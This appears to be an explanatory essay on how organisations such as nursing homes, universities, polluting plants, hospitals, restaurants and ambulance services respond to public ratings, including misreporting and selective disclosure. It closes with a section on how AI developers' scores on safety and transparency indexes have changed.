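People inside nursing homes tend to see their own efforts as more than trying to raise scores. In *Inside the Black Box of Improving on Nursing Home Quality Measures*, Davila and Shippee used interviews and observation to study 12 homes across three states, and found that most were trying to improve care itself and not merely their scores. These homes may be better than average, since they agreed to let researchers in. Davila and Shippee still concluded that the measures alone may not reflect the care a home gives. They recommended adding the experiences of residents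 and their families, which would cover some of the neglected work.

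## False reports, selective disclosure and harm moved to unrated firms

Effort diversion involves real work, but an organisation can also raise its score without doing any. Nursing homes, universities and factories supply much of the data behind their own ratings. A manager can send the rater a false figure, publish true figures while withholding the worst ones, or move the harm to a firm the rating doesn't cover. Researchers have usually detected these responses by finding a second record of the same conduct that the organisation had not prepared for the rater.

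### Nursing homes that report their own stars

At a congressional hearing in 2007, Senator Ron Wyden asked why Americans found it easier to shop for a washing machine than for a nursing home. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, then began giving each home between one and five stars. Government inspectors visit the home and decide its starting number. In the early years homes reported the other two parts themselves, namely their staffing (which CMS now takes from payroll records) and a set of measures of residents' health. Roughly,

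overall stars = inspectors' stars + 1 for each self-reported part with five stars − 1 for each with one star

A home that inspectors give three stars can therefore reach five through its own reports. In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) studied 1,219 California homes between 2009 and 2013 to find out whether they deserved the extra stars. In an earlier version, *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (2016), they calculated that three-star homes averaged a profit of $10.44 per resident per day and five-star homes $16.88. If the stars cause the difference, a home of average size, with 87 residents, would gain about $200,000 a year by moving from three stars to five.

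Two tests suggested that homes were inflating their self-reported ratings. A home's self-reported stars had almost no correlation with its inspection stars a year later (−0.09), although inspectors should have found better care if the reported gains were real. Han and colleagues also counted the complaints that the state had received about each home. Five-star homes that inspectors had also given five stars averaged 2.4 complaints. Homes that inspectors had given three stars, but whose self-reported measures raised them to five overall, averaged 4.1. That was close to the 4.6 at homes with three stars both from inspectors and overall.

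This is suggestive, but honest homes could produce some of the same results. A home that moves nurses from unpublished to published tasks, as in Lu's study, will report better figures without doing better at inspections. Some of the complaints had also already counted toward the inspection stars, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. The self-reports carried some information too, since homes that went from four stars to five had significantly fewer complaints than other homes with four stars from inspectors. Han and colleagues also found that homes with more profit to gain added more stars, but this is partly because of their measure, in which the homes with nothing to gain were those that already had five stars from inspectors and couldn't rise further.

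CMS publishes how many of a nursing home's residents take antipsychotic drugs, because some homes have used the drugs to sedate people with dementia. The count leaves out residents with schizophrenia, who may need the drugs, so a home can lower its figure by recording schizophrenia in people who don't have it, much like recording extra diabetes in bypass patients. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) includes rating adjustments for homes with erroneous schizophrenia records. CMS also planned, starting in January 2026, to supplement the homes' reports on these drugs with insurance claims, according to *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*, a notice from the homes' trade association, AHCA/NCAL.

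### What Columbia and Temple told U.S. News

Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia University, checked the figures behind his university's rise to second place in the U.S. News national ranking. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022) compares what Columbia told the magazine with other sources, including its reports to the government. Thaddeus's summary of the investigation lists several gaps. Columbia claimed that 96.5 per cent of its non-medical faculty worked full time, but its reports to the US Department of Education implied about 74.1 per cent. It also claimed six students for every teacher, when the magazine's own method gave between eight and eleven.

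Columbia's provost, Mary Boyce, announced that the university would review its data and submit nothing that year. In September 2022 the local news site I Love the Upper West Side quoted her admission that Columbia had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and for the share of faculty with the highest degree in their field. U.S. News then ranked Columbia 18th. Thaddeus also dismissed the new rank, telling a reporter that it would be "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was now worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley (Fortune, 2022). Columbia's admission doesn't settle whether anyone meant to deceive, but giving U.S. News inflated data was misreporting either way.

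In November 2021 a jury convicted Moshe Porat, a former dean of the business school at Temple University in Philadelphia, of wire fraud and conspiracy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Moshe Porat, et al*, the scheme ran from at least 2010 to 2018. Jewish Exponent reported that Porat and two colleagues inflated the number of students who had taken an admissions test, the work experience of part-time students and the number enrolled part-time. U.S. News repeatedly ranked the school's online MBA first in the country. The two colleagues pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced Porat to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. Times Higher Education described the case as the first trial of an American campus administrator over false ranking data.

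Prosecutors treated applicants, students and donors as the victims, because they had paid tuition or made gifts believing that the programmes were among the best. The fraud was worth committing only because these people trusted the ranking. The scheme collapsed in January 2018, when the school told U.S. News that it had overstated how many online students had submitted test scores. Thaddeus could find Columbia's discrepancies from outside the administration because the university had given different figures to two audiences. There were no public figures to compare with Temple's, which may be why its scheme lasted about eight years.

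### Toxic releases that fell on paper

Plants usually estimate the figures they send to the Toxics Release Inventory, the register that Chatterji and Toffel used. A plant can therefore report a lower number by changing its estimation method, changing what it counts as waste or deliberately underreporting.

In an audit published in 1998, Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller examined plants that had reported large changes in the programme's early years. Some reductions reflected real changes in how the plants operated, but others came only from changes in reporting, as when a plant relabelled waste it was already recycling so that it no longer had to report it. A 1996 study by John Brehm and James Hamilton looked at plants in Minnesota that failed to report at all. State officials found many of them, but they were mostly small polluters, and adding them barely changed the totals.

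De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations measured at the EPA's own monitors. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the measured concentrations did not always show a matching fall.

De Marchi and Hamilton also looked for signs of invention in the numbers themselves, using a regularity called Benford's law. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, the share beginning with the digit d is

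log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30 per cent of such figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. This is plausible for amounts that grow, because an amount that starts at 100 has to double before its first digit changes, while one that starts at 900 needs to grow by only a ninth. People who guess or invent numbers seldom reproduce the pattern. Where the monitors' readings had many low first digits and few high ones, the plants' reports should have too, but those for lead and nitric acid did not.

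Neither test can prove that a particular plant filed a false report. Air monitors also pick up pollution from traffic, distant sources and small plants that don't have to report, and honest rounding changes the pattern of first digits. Mistakes can overstate emissions as well as understate them. ProPublica once investigated what looked like flagrant and dangerous emissions in the register and found that the scandal wasn't real. The EPA now contacts plants each year to check their numbers, including those that report the largest increases or decreases.

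The errors don't necessarily invalidate the studies that used the register. A comparison between rated and unrated companies still works if all plants report equally badly, but not if a poor rating makes a company adjust its figures in its own favor more than its unrated competitors do. De Marchi and Hamilton did not test for that.

### Publishing the harmless figures

To detect selective disclosure, a researcher needs to know what a company left out, because everything it did publish may be true. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, tried to identify such omissions by 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007.

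They bought estimates from Trucost, a firm that calculates companies' environmental damage. Trucost divided each company's revenue among 464 industries and used national pollution registers to work out which substances a company in those industries would typically release or consume, and how much. It then put a price on the damage, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. The researchers could then calculate

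gap = share of relevant items disclosed − share of estimated damage that those items cover

In an earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel gave the example of a railway with 27 relevant pollutants that publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81 per cent. If those 22 cause 51 per cent of its damage, the gap between the two shares is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The railway would score 81 out of 100 on a scorecard that gave equal credit for each item, but 51 on one that weighted items by damage. The gap is negative for a company that publishes only its few worst pollutants.

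The measure captures which figures a company publishes, not how many, so a company that discloses nothing has a gap of zero, just like one that discloses everything. Marquis and Toffel repeated the analysis without the companies that disclosed nothing and got nearly the same results.

The dirtiest companies had the smallest gaps, meaning that they hid the least. A company whose estimated damage was one standard deviation worse had a gap about 0.1 smaller, nearly half of the gap's standard deviation. The difference was greatest among companies based in countries with many environmental groups, strong civil liberties and close ties to the rest of the world. Environmental groups and civil liberties had a detectable effect only on heavy polluters, not on the average company, as they would if activists concentrated on the worst offenders. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange also had smaller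 gaps, perhaps because they were used to stricter disclosure rules.

Marquis and Toffel's explanation is that companies avoid misleading disclosure when they expect to be caught. Another possibility is that companies in dirty industries tend to publish only their greenhouse gas emissions, which would make them look scrupulous whatever their motives. In steel and cement, greenhouse gases make up most of the estimated damage, so a steelmaker that publishes nothing else gets a strongly negative gap despite disclosing little. The study compared companies within broad industry groups, which only partly solves this problem. The damage estimates also rest on industry averages, so a clean steelmaker and a dirty one with the same sales get the same estimate. The researchers could not observe intent, and some companies may publish whichever figures they happen to have.

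### Selling the polluting plant

If a company sells a polluting plant and the buyer runs it as before, the sale moves the pollution to another company without reducing it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, looked for this in 888 American deals that transferred 1,105 plants between 2000 and 2020. They could follow a plant after it was sold because the Toxics Release Inventory records pollution by plant. Companies were more likely to sell plants that polluted heavily. Bad publicity or a fine over an environmental incident nearly doubled a company's chance of selling a polluting plant, which was otherwise a little over 1 per cent a year. Such incidents had no effect on sales of other assets.

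After the sale, pollution at the plants did not fall relative to plants that had not changed owner, and the new owners did not do more to prevent or treat waste. Duchin and colleagues found that pollution at the buyers' and sellers' other plants also stayed about the same, so the sellers weren't keeping the plants they knew how to clean up, and the buyers weren't cleaning up elsewhere. Total pollution therefore did not decline. The sold plants were no more likely than others to close, so the sellers weren't just disposing of obsolete sites.

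The sellers did well out of it:

- Their environmental scores from KLD, the rating agency in Chatterji and Toffel's study, rose by about 0.22 points, or 27 per cent of a standard deviation. KLD's score is the number of strengths minus the number of concerns, so this amounts to one net point for every four or five sellers.
- Their chance of facing an EPA enforcement action in a given year fell by 4 to 8 percentage points.
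- Their managers became about 12 percentage points more likely to mention environmental improvements in calls with investors.

Companies that sold other kinds of assets saw none of these changes. Many sellers also kept doing business with the plants they had sold. Buyers were disproportionately the seller's existing suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, and other buyers formed such ties after the deal.

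The buyers faced only modestly less pressure than the sellers. They were about 8 percentage points more likely to be privately owned and 5 points more likely to have no environmental rating. With differences this small, many plants must have gone to companies much like the ones that sold them.

Part of the rise in sellers' ratings could also be the usual recovery from a bad year, because many sold after an environmental incident. The comparison with ordinary asset sales doesn't rule this out, since incidents had not prompted those sales. The plants' owners supply the pollution figures, so if a private buyer reports less carefully than a listed seller did, pollution may have risen while the reported figure stayed level.

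Whether a company that raises its score by selling a polluting plant is gaming the rating depends on what the rating is meant to measure. An investor who wants to avoid companies with environmental liabilities gets accurate information, because the seller no longer has the plant. But someone who lives beside the plant does not care who owns it, and the seller's higher score is undeserved if the rating is meant to reflect total pollution.

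### How common each response is

Scandals can't give a rate, because

share caught = share that misreport × chance of being caught

If 1 per cent of universities are caught misreporting, the true share could be 1 per cent if every offender is caught, or 20 per cent if only one in twenty is. University rankings seem to lack any systematic check, so Columbia and Temple could be exceptional or fairly ordinary. Estimating the true share requires checking every university, or a sample chosen without regard to suspicion.

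CMS publishes how often each nursing home's residents suffer a fall with major injury, based on the homes' own reports. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked for missing falls using hospital bills, because hospitals bill Medicare for treating these injuries and have no reason to hide them. For *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the office identified 42,864 such falls among nursing-home residents on Medicare from hospital bills for July 2022 to June 2023, then looked for each one in the homes' records. Homes had left out 43 per cent of them. The share ranged from 21 per cent in South Dakota to 64 per cent in Washington, DC, and was highest in large, commercial and chain-owned homes, according to the *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) from LTCCC, an advocacy group for residents. The same office's *Home Health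 Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found that agencies caring for people in their own homes did even worse.

As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the ratings mislead because some homes underreport more than others. If two homes each have ten serious falls and one reports eight while the other reports four, families will think the second is twice as safe.

But 43 per cent is a share of falls, not of homes, and it doesn't separate deceit from carelessness. A busy nurse might not have gone back to the form after the resident left for hospital. The inspector general's office noted that homes may have a reason not to report events that lower their scores, but that doesn't prove they withheld reports because of it.

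Han and colleagues' estimate for the star ratings is much lower. They selected 1,345 annual records from homes that looked honest, meaning that self-reporting had not raised their stars and that they had few complaints for their level. They used these records to estimate the highest rating a home could plausibly get given characteristics such as its size and ownership. Of the remaining 3,033 records, 184 (6 per cent) were above that limit. A looser statistical threshold raised the figure to 12.5 per cent, and the published version gives a range of 6 to 8.5 per cent. In its summary, NIHCM (2017), the foundation that funded the work, described the result as at least 6 per cent "of the nursing homes", but the 184 records are only about 4 per cent of the full set.

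The method could miss a home that inflates its figures only to a believable level, and it could wrongly flag an honest one. The researchers chose their honest group partly because its ratings had not gone up, so a home that had earned an extra star through excellent staffing might look suspicious. The result is also compatible with the 43 per cent figure for falls, because a home can leave out several falls without gaining a star, and Han and colleagues' method would not detect the omission.

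No rate is available for selective disclosure, but the mean gap in Marquis and Toffel's data was −0.10, so the typical company's disclosures leaned slightly toward its more damaging pollutants. Individual gaps ranged from −0.94 to 0.63. Some companies were reporting mostly on their less harmful pollutants, but by this measure the practice was not the norm among large listed companies in the mid-2000s.

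Duchin and colleagues' 1,105 sold plants are about 3 per cent of the 37,564 plants in their data. This share is a rough measure of how often companies move harm to other firms by selling plants. It includes plants sold for other reasons but omits sales to private equity firms and other financial buyers, which the main sample left out. It also misses companies that keep their plants and hire a contractor to do the dirtiest work.

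## Whose reaction makes a rated organisation respond

Customers might leave a badly rated organisation, neighbours and colleagues might think less of it, or a superior might dismiss its manager. The rated people may also dislike learning that they are bad at their jobs. Publishing a rating usually sets off all of these reactions at once, so a change in conduct doesn't show which one mattered. A few studies come closer to showing this because they cover settings where only some audiences saw the rating, or where one audience could not react.

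### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

In the autumn of 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care for its staff, published a report on 24 local hospitals. It rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications in areas such as heart and maternity care. The report went into the Madison newspaper and to many employees' homes. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, built an experiment around the report by randomly dividing the state's other 98 general hospitals into two groups. Each hospital in one group received a private report on its own performance, while those in the other group received no report.

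If hospitals only need to know that they are doing badly, a private report should work as well as a public one. Nine months later the researchers asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
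| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |

The bottom row is the most informative because low-scoring hospitals in the first two groups had the same information about themselves. All three groups named the same overall priorities, such as pain control and preventing falls, so the public report doesn't seem to have diverted hospitals from their other work on a large scale. Doctors' practices in a later Wisconsin scheme, however, had to choose which of the published measures to act on, according to the Commonwealth Fund.

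Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) followed up in *Hospital Performance Reports* to check whether the activity had led to better results. Of the eight hospitals that the public report had marked as worse than expected in maternity care, only one still had that mark two years later. About two-thirds of the low scorers with a private report still had it, as did almost as large a share of those with no report. Hospitals that scored low through bad luck would tend to score better the next time, but that should have happened equally in all three groups.

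The result is less secure than it looks. In an analysis that allowed for hospital size, hospitals with private reports improved as much as those in the public report, and both improved more than hospitals with no report. This was because of one large regional hospital, whose rating got worse after publication. Without it, the hospitals in the public report again improved more than those with private reports, but excluding a hospital after seeing the results is a weak way to defend the finding. The 24 hospitals in the public report were also not chosen at random, and local employers may already have been pressing them about quality. When the researchers asked staff at these hospitals how their scores would improve, 15 per cent expected the improvement to come only from changes in how the hospital coded its records.

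Managers of low-rated hospitals expected the report to hurt their public image but not their share of patients. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and, as the managers had expected, found no shift toward better-rated hospitals. Only 4 per cent of the people who had come across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital in the first months, and 10 per cent did so over two years. Far more of them talked about it. Before publication, 40 per cent of people could name a low-rated hospital. Among those who had come across the report, 63 per cent could do so soon after publication and 46 per cent could two years later.

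Patients had an unusual reason not to switch hospitals. More than 85 per cent of doctors in the area belonged to groups that worked with a single hospital, so switching usually meant changing doctor. Competition for patients may not matter much elsewhere either. *Effect of market competition on hospital performance for heart failure* (2011) found only small differences in quality scores between American hospitals in more and less competitive markets. A hospital with a bad reputation can still lose donations, which averaged $250,000 a year in the Alliance's area, and may find it harder to hire.

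Similar reports have often achieved less. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) found that the effects of employers' hospital report cards varied greatly across eleven communities, partly because hospitals and employers fought over the method and whether to publish at all. *Public reporting of provider performance*, a review, describes the effects of report cards as real but small. It suggests this is partly because most early reports labelled the great majority of providers "average", which gives a hospital little to be ashamed of. The Alliance's report, by contrast, gave a third of its hospitals a bad mark for maternity care.

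### Surgeons' pride and patients' choices

People care about doing their job well as well as about what others think of them. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) used Pennsylvania's report cards on bypass surgery to try to separate the desire to do good work from the profit motive. A surgeon who cares only about income should respond to a report card only to the extent that it changes how many patients they get. Kolstad therefore estimated how patients chose surgeons, and used this to estimate how much business each surgeon stood to gain by improving.

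Surgeons also learned from the report cards how their risk-adjusted death rates compared with those of others. Two surgeons might each stand to gain five patients a year by lowering their death rate, but one already knew roughly where he stood, while the other had thought she was above average and learns that she isn't. If she then improves more than he does, extra patients can't explain the difference. Kolstad found that surgeons responded about four times as strongly to this kind of news as to profit.

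The ratio could be large even if pride is a weak motive, because profit is also a weak motive if few patients choose a surgeon by death rate. Kolstad's intrinsic motive also covers everything unrelated to patient demand, which could include embarrassment in front of colleagues or pressure from the head of the department. Publicity does seem to matter, since the Pennsylvania research that Healthcare Economist summarised found little improvement while the report cards were private. Kolstad measured quality by death rates, so some of the improvement could have come from surgeons turning away patients whose risk the formula understated.

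### Grades in restaurant windows

Diners can react to a rating much more easily than patients, because a diner can read it at the door and go to another restaurant. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had already been scoring the restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

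Before hygiene grades appeared, restaurants' sales did not respond to their hygiene scores. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found from sales tax records that an A then brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90, although Jin and Leslie attributed a rise of only about 5 per cent to the grades. Scores rose almost as much in cities in the county that were slow to require restaurants to display their grade cards. Owners there may have cleaned up because they expected the rule to reach them soon.

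Higher scores could also mean that inspectors had become more lenient. Jin and Leslie recognised this, so they used hospital records, which neither restaurants nor inspectors produce. The disputed 20 per cent fall in admissions for foodborne illness comes from those records. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on revenue or scores.

### The dispute over hospital admissions

Jin and Leslie compared the change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. They also looked at other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which cleaner kitchens shouldn't affect. If something unrelated to food, such as a change in how hospitals admit patients, had reduced all digestive admissions in Los Angeles, admissions for these other disorders would have fallen too.

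| Change in admissions after January 1998 | Foodborne | Other digestive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −25% | −2% | −23 points |
| Rest of Southern California | −25% | −2% | −23 points |
| Northern California | −6% | −2% | −4 points |

The grades appear to have cut foodborne illness by 19 points (23 − 4) when Los Angeles is compared with the north, but to have had no effect when it is compared with the rest of Southern California. Which estimate is better depends on which region more closely shows what would have happened in Los Angeles without the grades.

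Ho and colleagues argue that the rest of Southern California is the better comparison for Los Angeles. Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered 1995 to 1999. A longer series, from 1983 to 2009, shows that admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994, during a salmonella outbreak across Southern California, and were already falling when grading began. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original method to nearby counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The estimated effect was nearly as large as the one for Los Angeles.

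Ho and colleagues also found that Jin and Leslie's equation was missing a term. The equation let foodborne and other digestive illness follow different paths in Los Angeles but treated them as moving together everywhere else. A simple before-and-after version would therefore never subtract the comparison region's own difference. With the invented figures, the estimate would be −23 points whichever region served as the comparison. When Ho and colleagues used the rest of Southern California as the comparison and added the missing term, the effect of the grades disappeared. It also disappeared with the whole state as the comparison, once they included campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

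In Jin and Leslie's reply, the result is weaker when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of southern California. Grades could still have had a real benefit if restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaned up too, perhaps because they belonged to the same chains or expected grades of their own. But the receding outbreak is a simpler explanation, because this spillover would have to be about as large in places without grades as the effect in Los Angeles, and it can't explain a fall in illness that began years before anyone proposed grades.

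That doesn't show the grades failed to prevent illness. A few outbreaks cause most of these admissions, so the numbers fluctuate a lot. In an earlier draft, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reported that methods strict enough to avoid false alarms could not have detected even a substantial benefit.

Without the hospital evidence, it is unclear how much of the rise in hygiene scores was real. The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and large differences between inspectors in New York. Diners plainly cared about the grades, and restaurants had money to gain from an A, but a more lenient inspector could give them one even if their kitchens were no cleaner.

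Separate evidence suggests that customers respond to scores they see while choosing where to buy. San Francisco worked with the review site Yelp to show official hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced intentions to buy from them by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

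### Ambulance services that nobody chooses

People who call an ambulance can't choose which service sends it, so an ambulance service can't lose customers. From 2002 to 2005 the English government nevertheless rated each service from zero to three stars every year. The most demanding target was to respond within eight minutes to 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. A service that managed fewer than 65 per cent got no stars. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, counted how many of about 31 services met this target, and how many met standards for less urgent calls, which affected the star rating less or not at all.

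| Services meeting the standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls within 8 minutes (decisive for the stars) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| Other calls within 14 or 19 minutes (minor, and not counted for part of 2004–05) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Other calls within 8 minutes (never counted) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wales had set the same eight-minute target as England for 2001, but published no star ratings. Its ambulances never reached 65 per cent of the most urgent calls in time, and the government responded by lowering the target to 65 per cent in 2004 and 60 per cent in 2005. The Welsh service was slower than rural English services despite spending more per head, so money doesn't explain the gap. Scotland's ambulances also reached fewer than 60 per cent in time, but this is weaker evidence because the Scottish target wasn't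 due until 2007–08.

Bevan and Hamblin attribute England's results to the threat of public humiliation. When the government first gave hospitals star ratings in 2001, the health secretary called the twelve with no stars the "dirty dozen". Staff at one zero-star hospital said that nurses wanted changing rooms because strangers were accosting them when they wore their uniforms in the street. Low-rated hospitals also reported trouble recruiting.

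But the chief executives of six of the twelve hospitals lost their jobs. A manager who speeds up the ambulances to avoid dismissal is responding to a boss rather than the public, and Bevan and Hamblin acknowledge they can't separate the two motives. The Wisconsin experiment is better evidence of reputation's effect, because the Alliance couldn't dismiss anyone.

Some of England's gains existed only in the records. The government's health inspectorate plotted each service's urgent calls by response time. The numbers should decline smoothly as response times lengthen, but at some services they piled up just before eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. The inspectors used the number of calls answered in seven to eight minutes to predict how many to expect between eight and nine, and often found far fewer. Staff had "corrected" the times of late arrivals by hand at about a third of services.

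The inspectorate estimated that the worst of these corrections added no more than 6 percentage points to a service's result. Performance had risen by up to 20 points since 1999, so most of the increase must have come from something else. The other causes could include real changes, such as better shift patterns and new vehicles, and kinds of gaming that leave no bump at eight minutes. Services decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category varied fivefold. In 2006 an audit found that six of the 31 services had misreported response times. Some had started the clock late, and others had changed a call's urgency afterwards to suit the time it had taken.

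Some services also reportedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes. That would save lives in the towns but put rural patients at greater risk. Staff commonly complained that reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient's life "is seen as a failure". Hospitals had a separate target to see emergency patients within four hours, and some met it by leaving patients waiting in ambulances outside, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

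The eight-minute target had a medical basis. A Scottish study of cardiac arrests found that 6 per cent of patients survived to leave hospital, and estimated that this would rise to 8 per cent if ambulances arrived within eight minutes and 10 per cent if they arrived within five. The star ratings did not measure survival, so nobody knows how many lives the faster times saved. The focus on speed continued after the star ratings ended. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011) found that English services reached 74.3 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes in 2009–10. It also found that services were sending several vehicles to the same incident, which added up to millions of unnecessary journeys.

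### What makes a rating hard to ignore

Hibbard and colleagues thought that, to prompt a response, a report must circulate widely, clearly show who performs best and worst, and be expected to have a follow-up. Bevan and Hamblin tested these conditions against other schemes. Scotland published hospital outcomes in a form meant to avoid damaging any hospital's reputation, and staff rarely used them. In New York, the hospitals that used the bypass surgery figures to improve were mostly those the state had named as poor performers. Hospitals in the middle had the same detailed data but made little use of it.

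Organisations are also more likely to respond to a rating if readers see it when they have a decision to make. Diners see a grade in a restaurant window as they choose where to eat, whereas a newspaper supplement about hospitals mostly reaches people who aren't ill. Readers who aren't customers can matter too. England's star ratings reached ministers deciding whether to keep a chief executive and nurses deciding where to apply for work.

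The rated organisation must also have something to lose. A poorly rated restaurant loses sales and a poorly rated hospital may lose donations, but when the Welsh ambulance service missed its target, it was given an easier one.

Managers who expect another rating have a reason to act rather than wait for public attention to fade. Los Angeles inspected restaurants about twice a year, and England awarded stars annually. The Wisconsin hospitals expected a second report within about two years and began working to improve. The Alliance never published one, and a rater could probably prompt improvement this way only once.

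The same pressures make gaming more attractive. The best-documented gaming in these cases comes from England, where a bad result could end a career, though investigators also looked harder there than in Wales or Scotland. Bevan and Hamblin accept that if nobody games a rating, probably nobody takes it seriously, but they blame the government for doing so little about gaming once it knew. In 2003 the inspectorate identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders for altering response times. Between April 2005 and July 2006, after at least two changes of leadership, its control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 further life-threatening calls.

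## How AI developers have responded to safety and transparency scorecards

Public ratings of the companies that build the most capable AI models began only in October 2023. No independent record comparable to a pollution register or a hospital bill shows how safely these developers work. The evidence on how they respond to ratings therefore comes mostly from the scorecards themselves, and interpreting a change in grades requires knowing how each scorecard works.

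### Who grades AI developers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology, has graded AI developers since late 2024. Its newest *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. FLI's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, other researchers' safety tests and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, though not every expert grades every domain. FLI converts the grades to numbers, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0, averages them within each domain, and then averages the domains.

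The experts don't use fixed weights within a domain. One may care most about outside testing and another about whether the company pays people to find flaws, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. A company therefore can't work out exactly how a given change would affect its grade.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness, not safety. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it discloses, such as the amount of training data or the energy used in training, each worth one point. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and each company saw its draft score and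 could respond before publication.

SaferAI, another non-profit, grades only safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score has four equal parts, one of which is identifying risks. A sample of SaferAI's weights in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) shows how far one criterion can move the total. Covering the risks already known from research makes up half of a group of criteria, the group makes up 40 per cent of risk identification, and risk identification makes up a quarter of the total:

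0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 per cent

Anthropic got half marks on this criterion, which added 2.5 points to its total out of 100.

Anthropic came first in the 2025 study with 34 per cent, and OpenAI came second with 33. The median was 18, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54. The Emirati company G42 came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped it write its framework. SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, also counted research papers and other documents, so its scores aren't comparable with the 2025 scores. FLI reports that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

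Zach Stein-Perlman ran the fourth scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which rated developers based on public information. He announced a redesign in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, writing that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

Like the agencies that rate companies for investors, these raters can disagree. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, while SaferAI gave DeepMind 20 and Meta 21. Stelling and colleagues say they gave credit only for explicit commitments in a company's safety framework, and DeepMind's often used phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and FLI also counted things like safety research. The scorecards aren't fully independent, because FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks.

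### Why transparency scores rose and then fell

The Transparency Index has the longest record of the four. Nine companies appeared in both of its last two editions, and six of those were also in the first. Their scores were as follows.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
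| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| *Average of all companies scored that year* | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The pattern in the bottom row partly reflects companies disclosing more after the first index and then disclosing less, as the index team's announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), suggests. Several other things also changed at the same time.

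In 2023 the researchers searched for information that companies had already published. In 2024 they asked each company to fill in a report, which the researchers then published, so a company could earn points for information that no outsider had seen. Companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. This new information accounted for about half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the 21-point rise to these reports.

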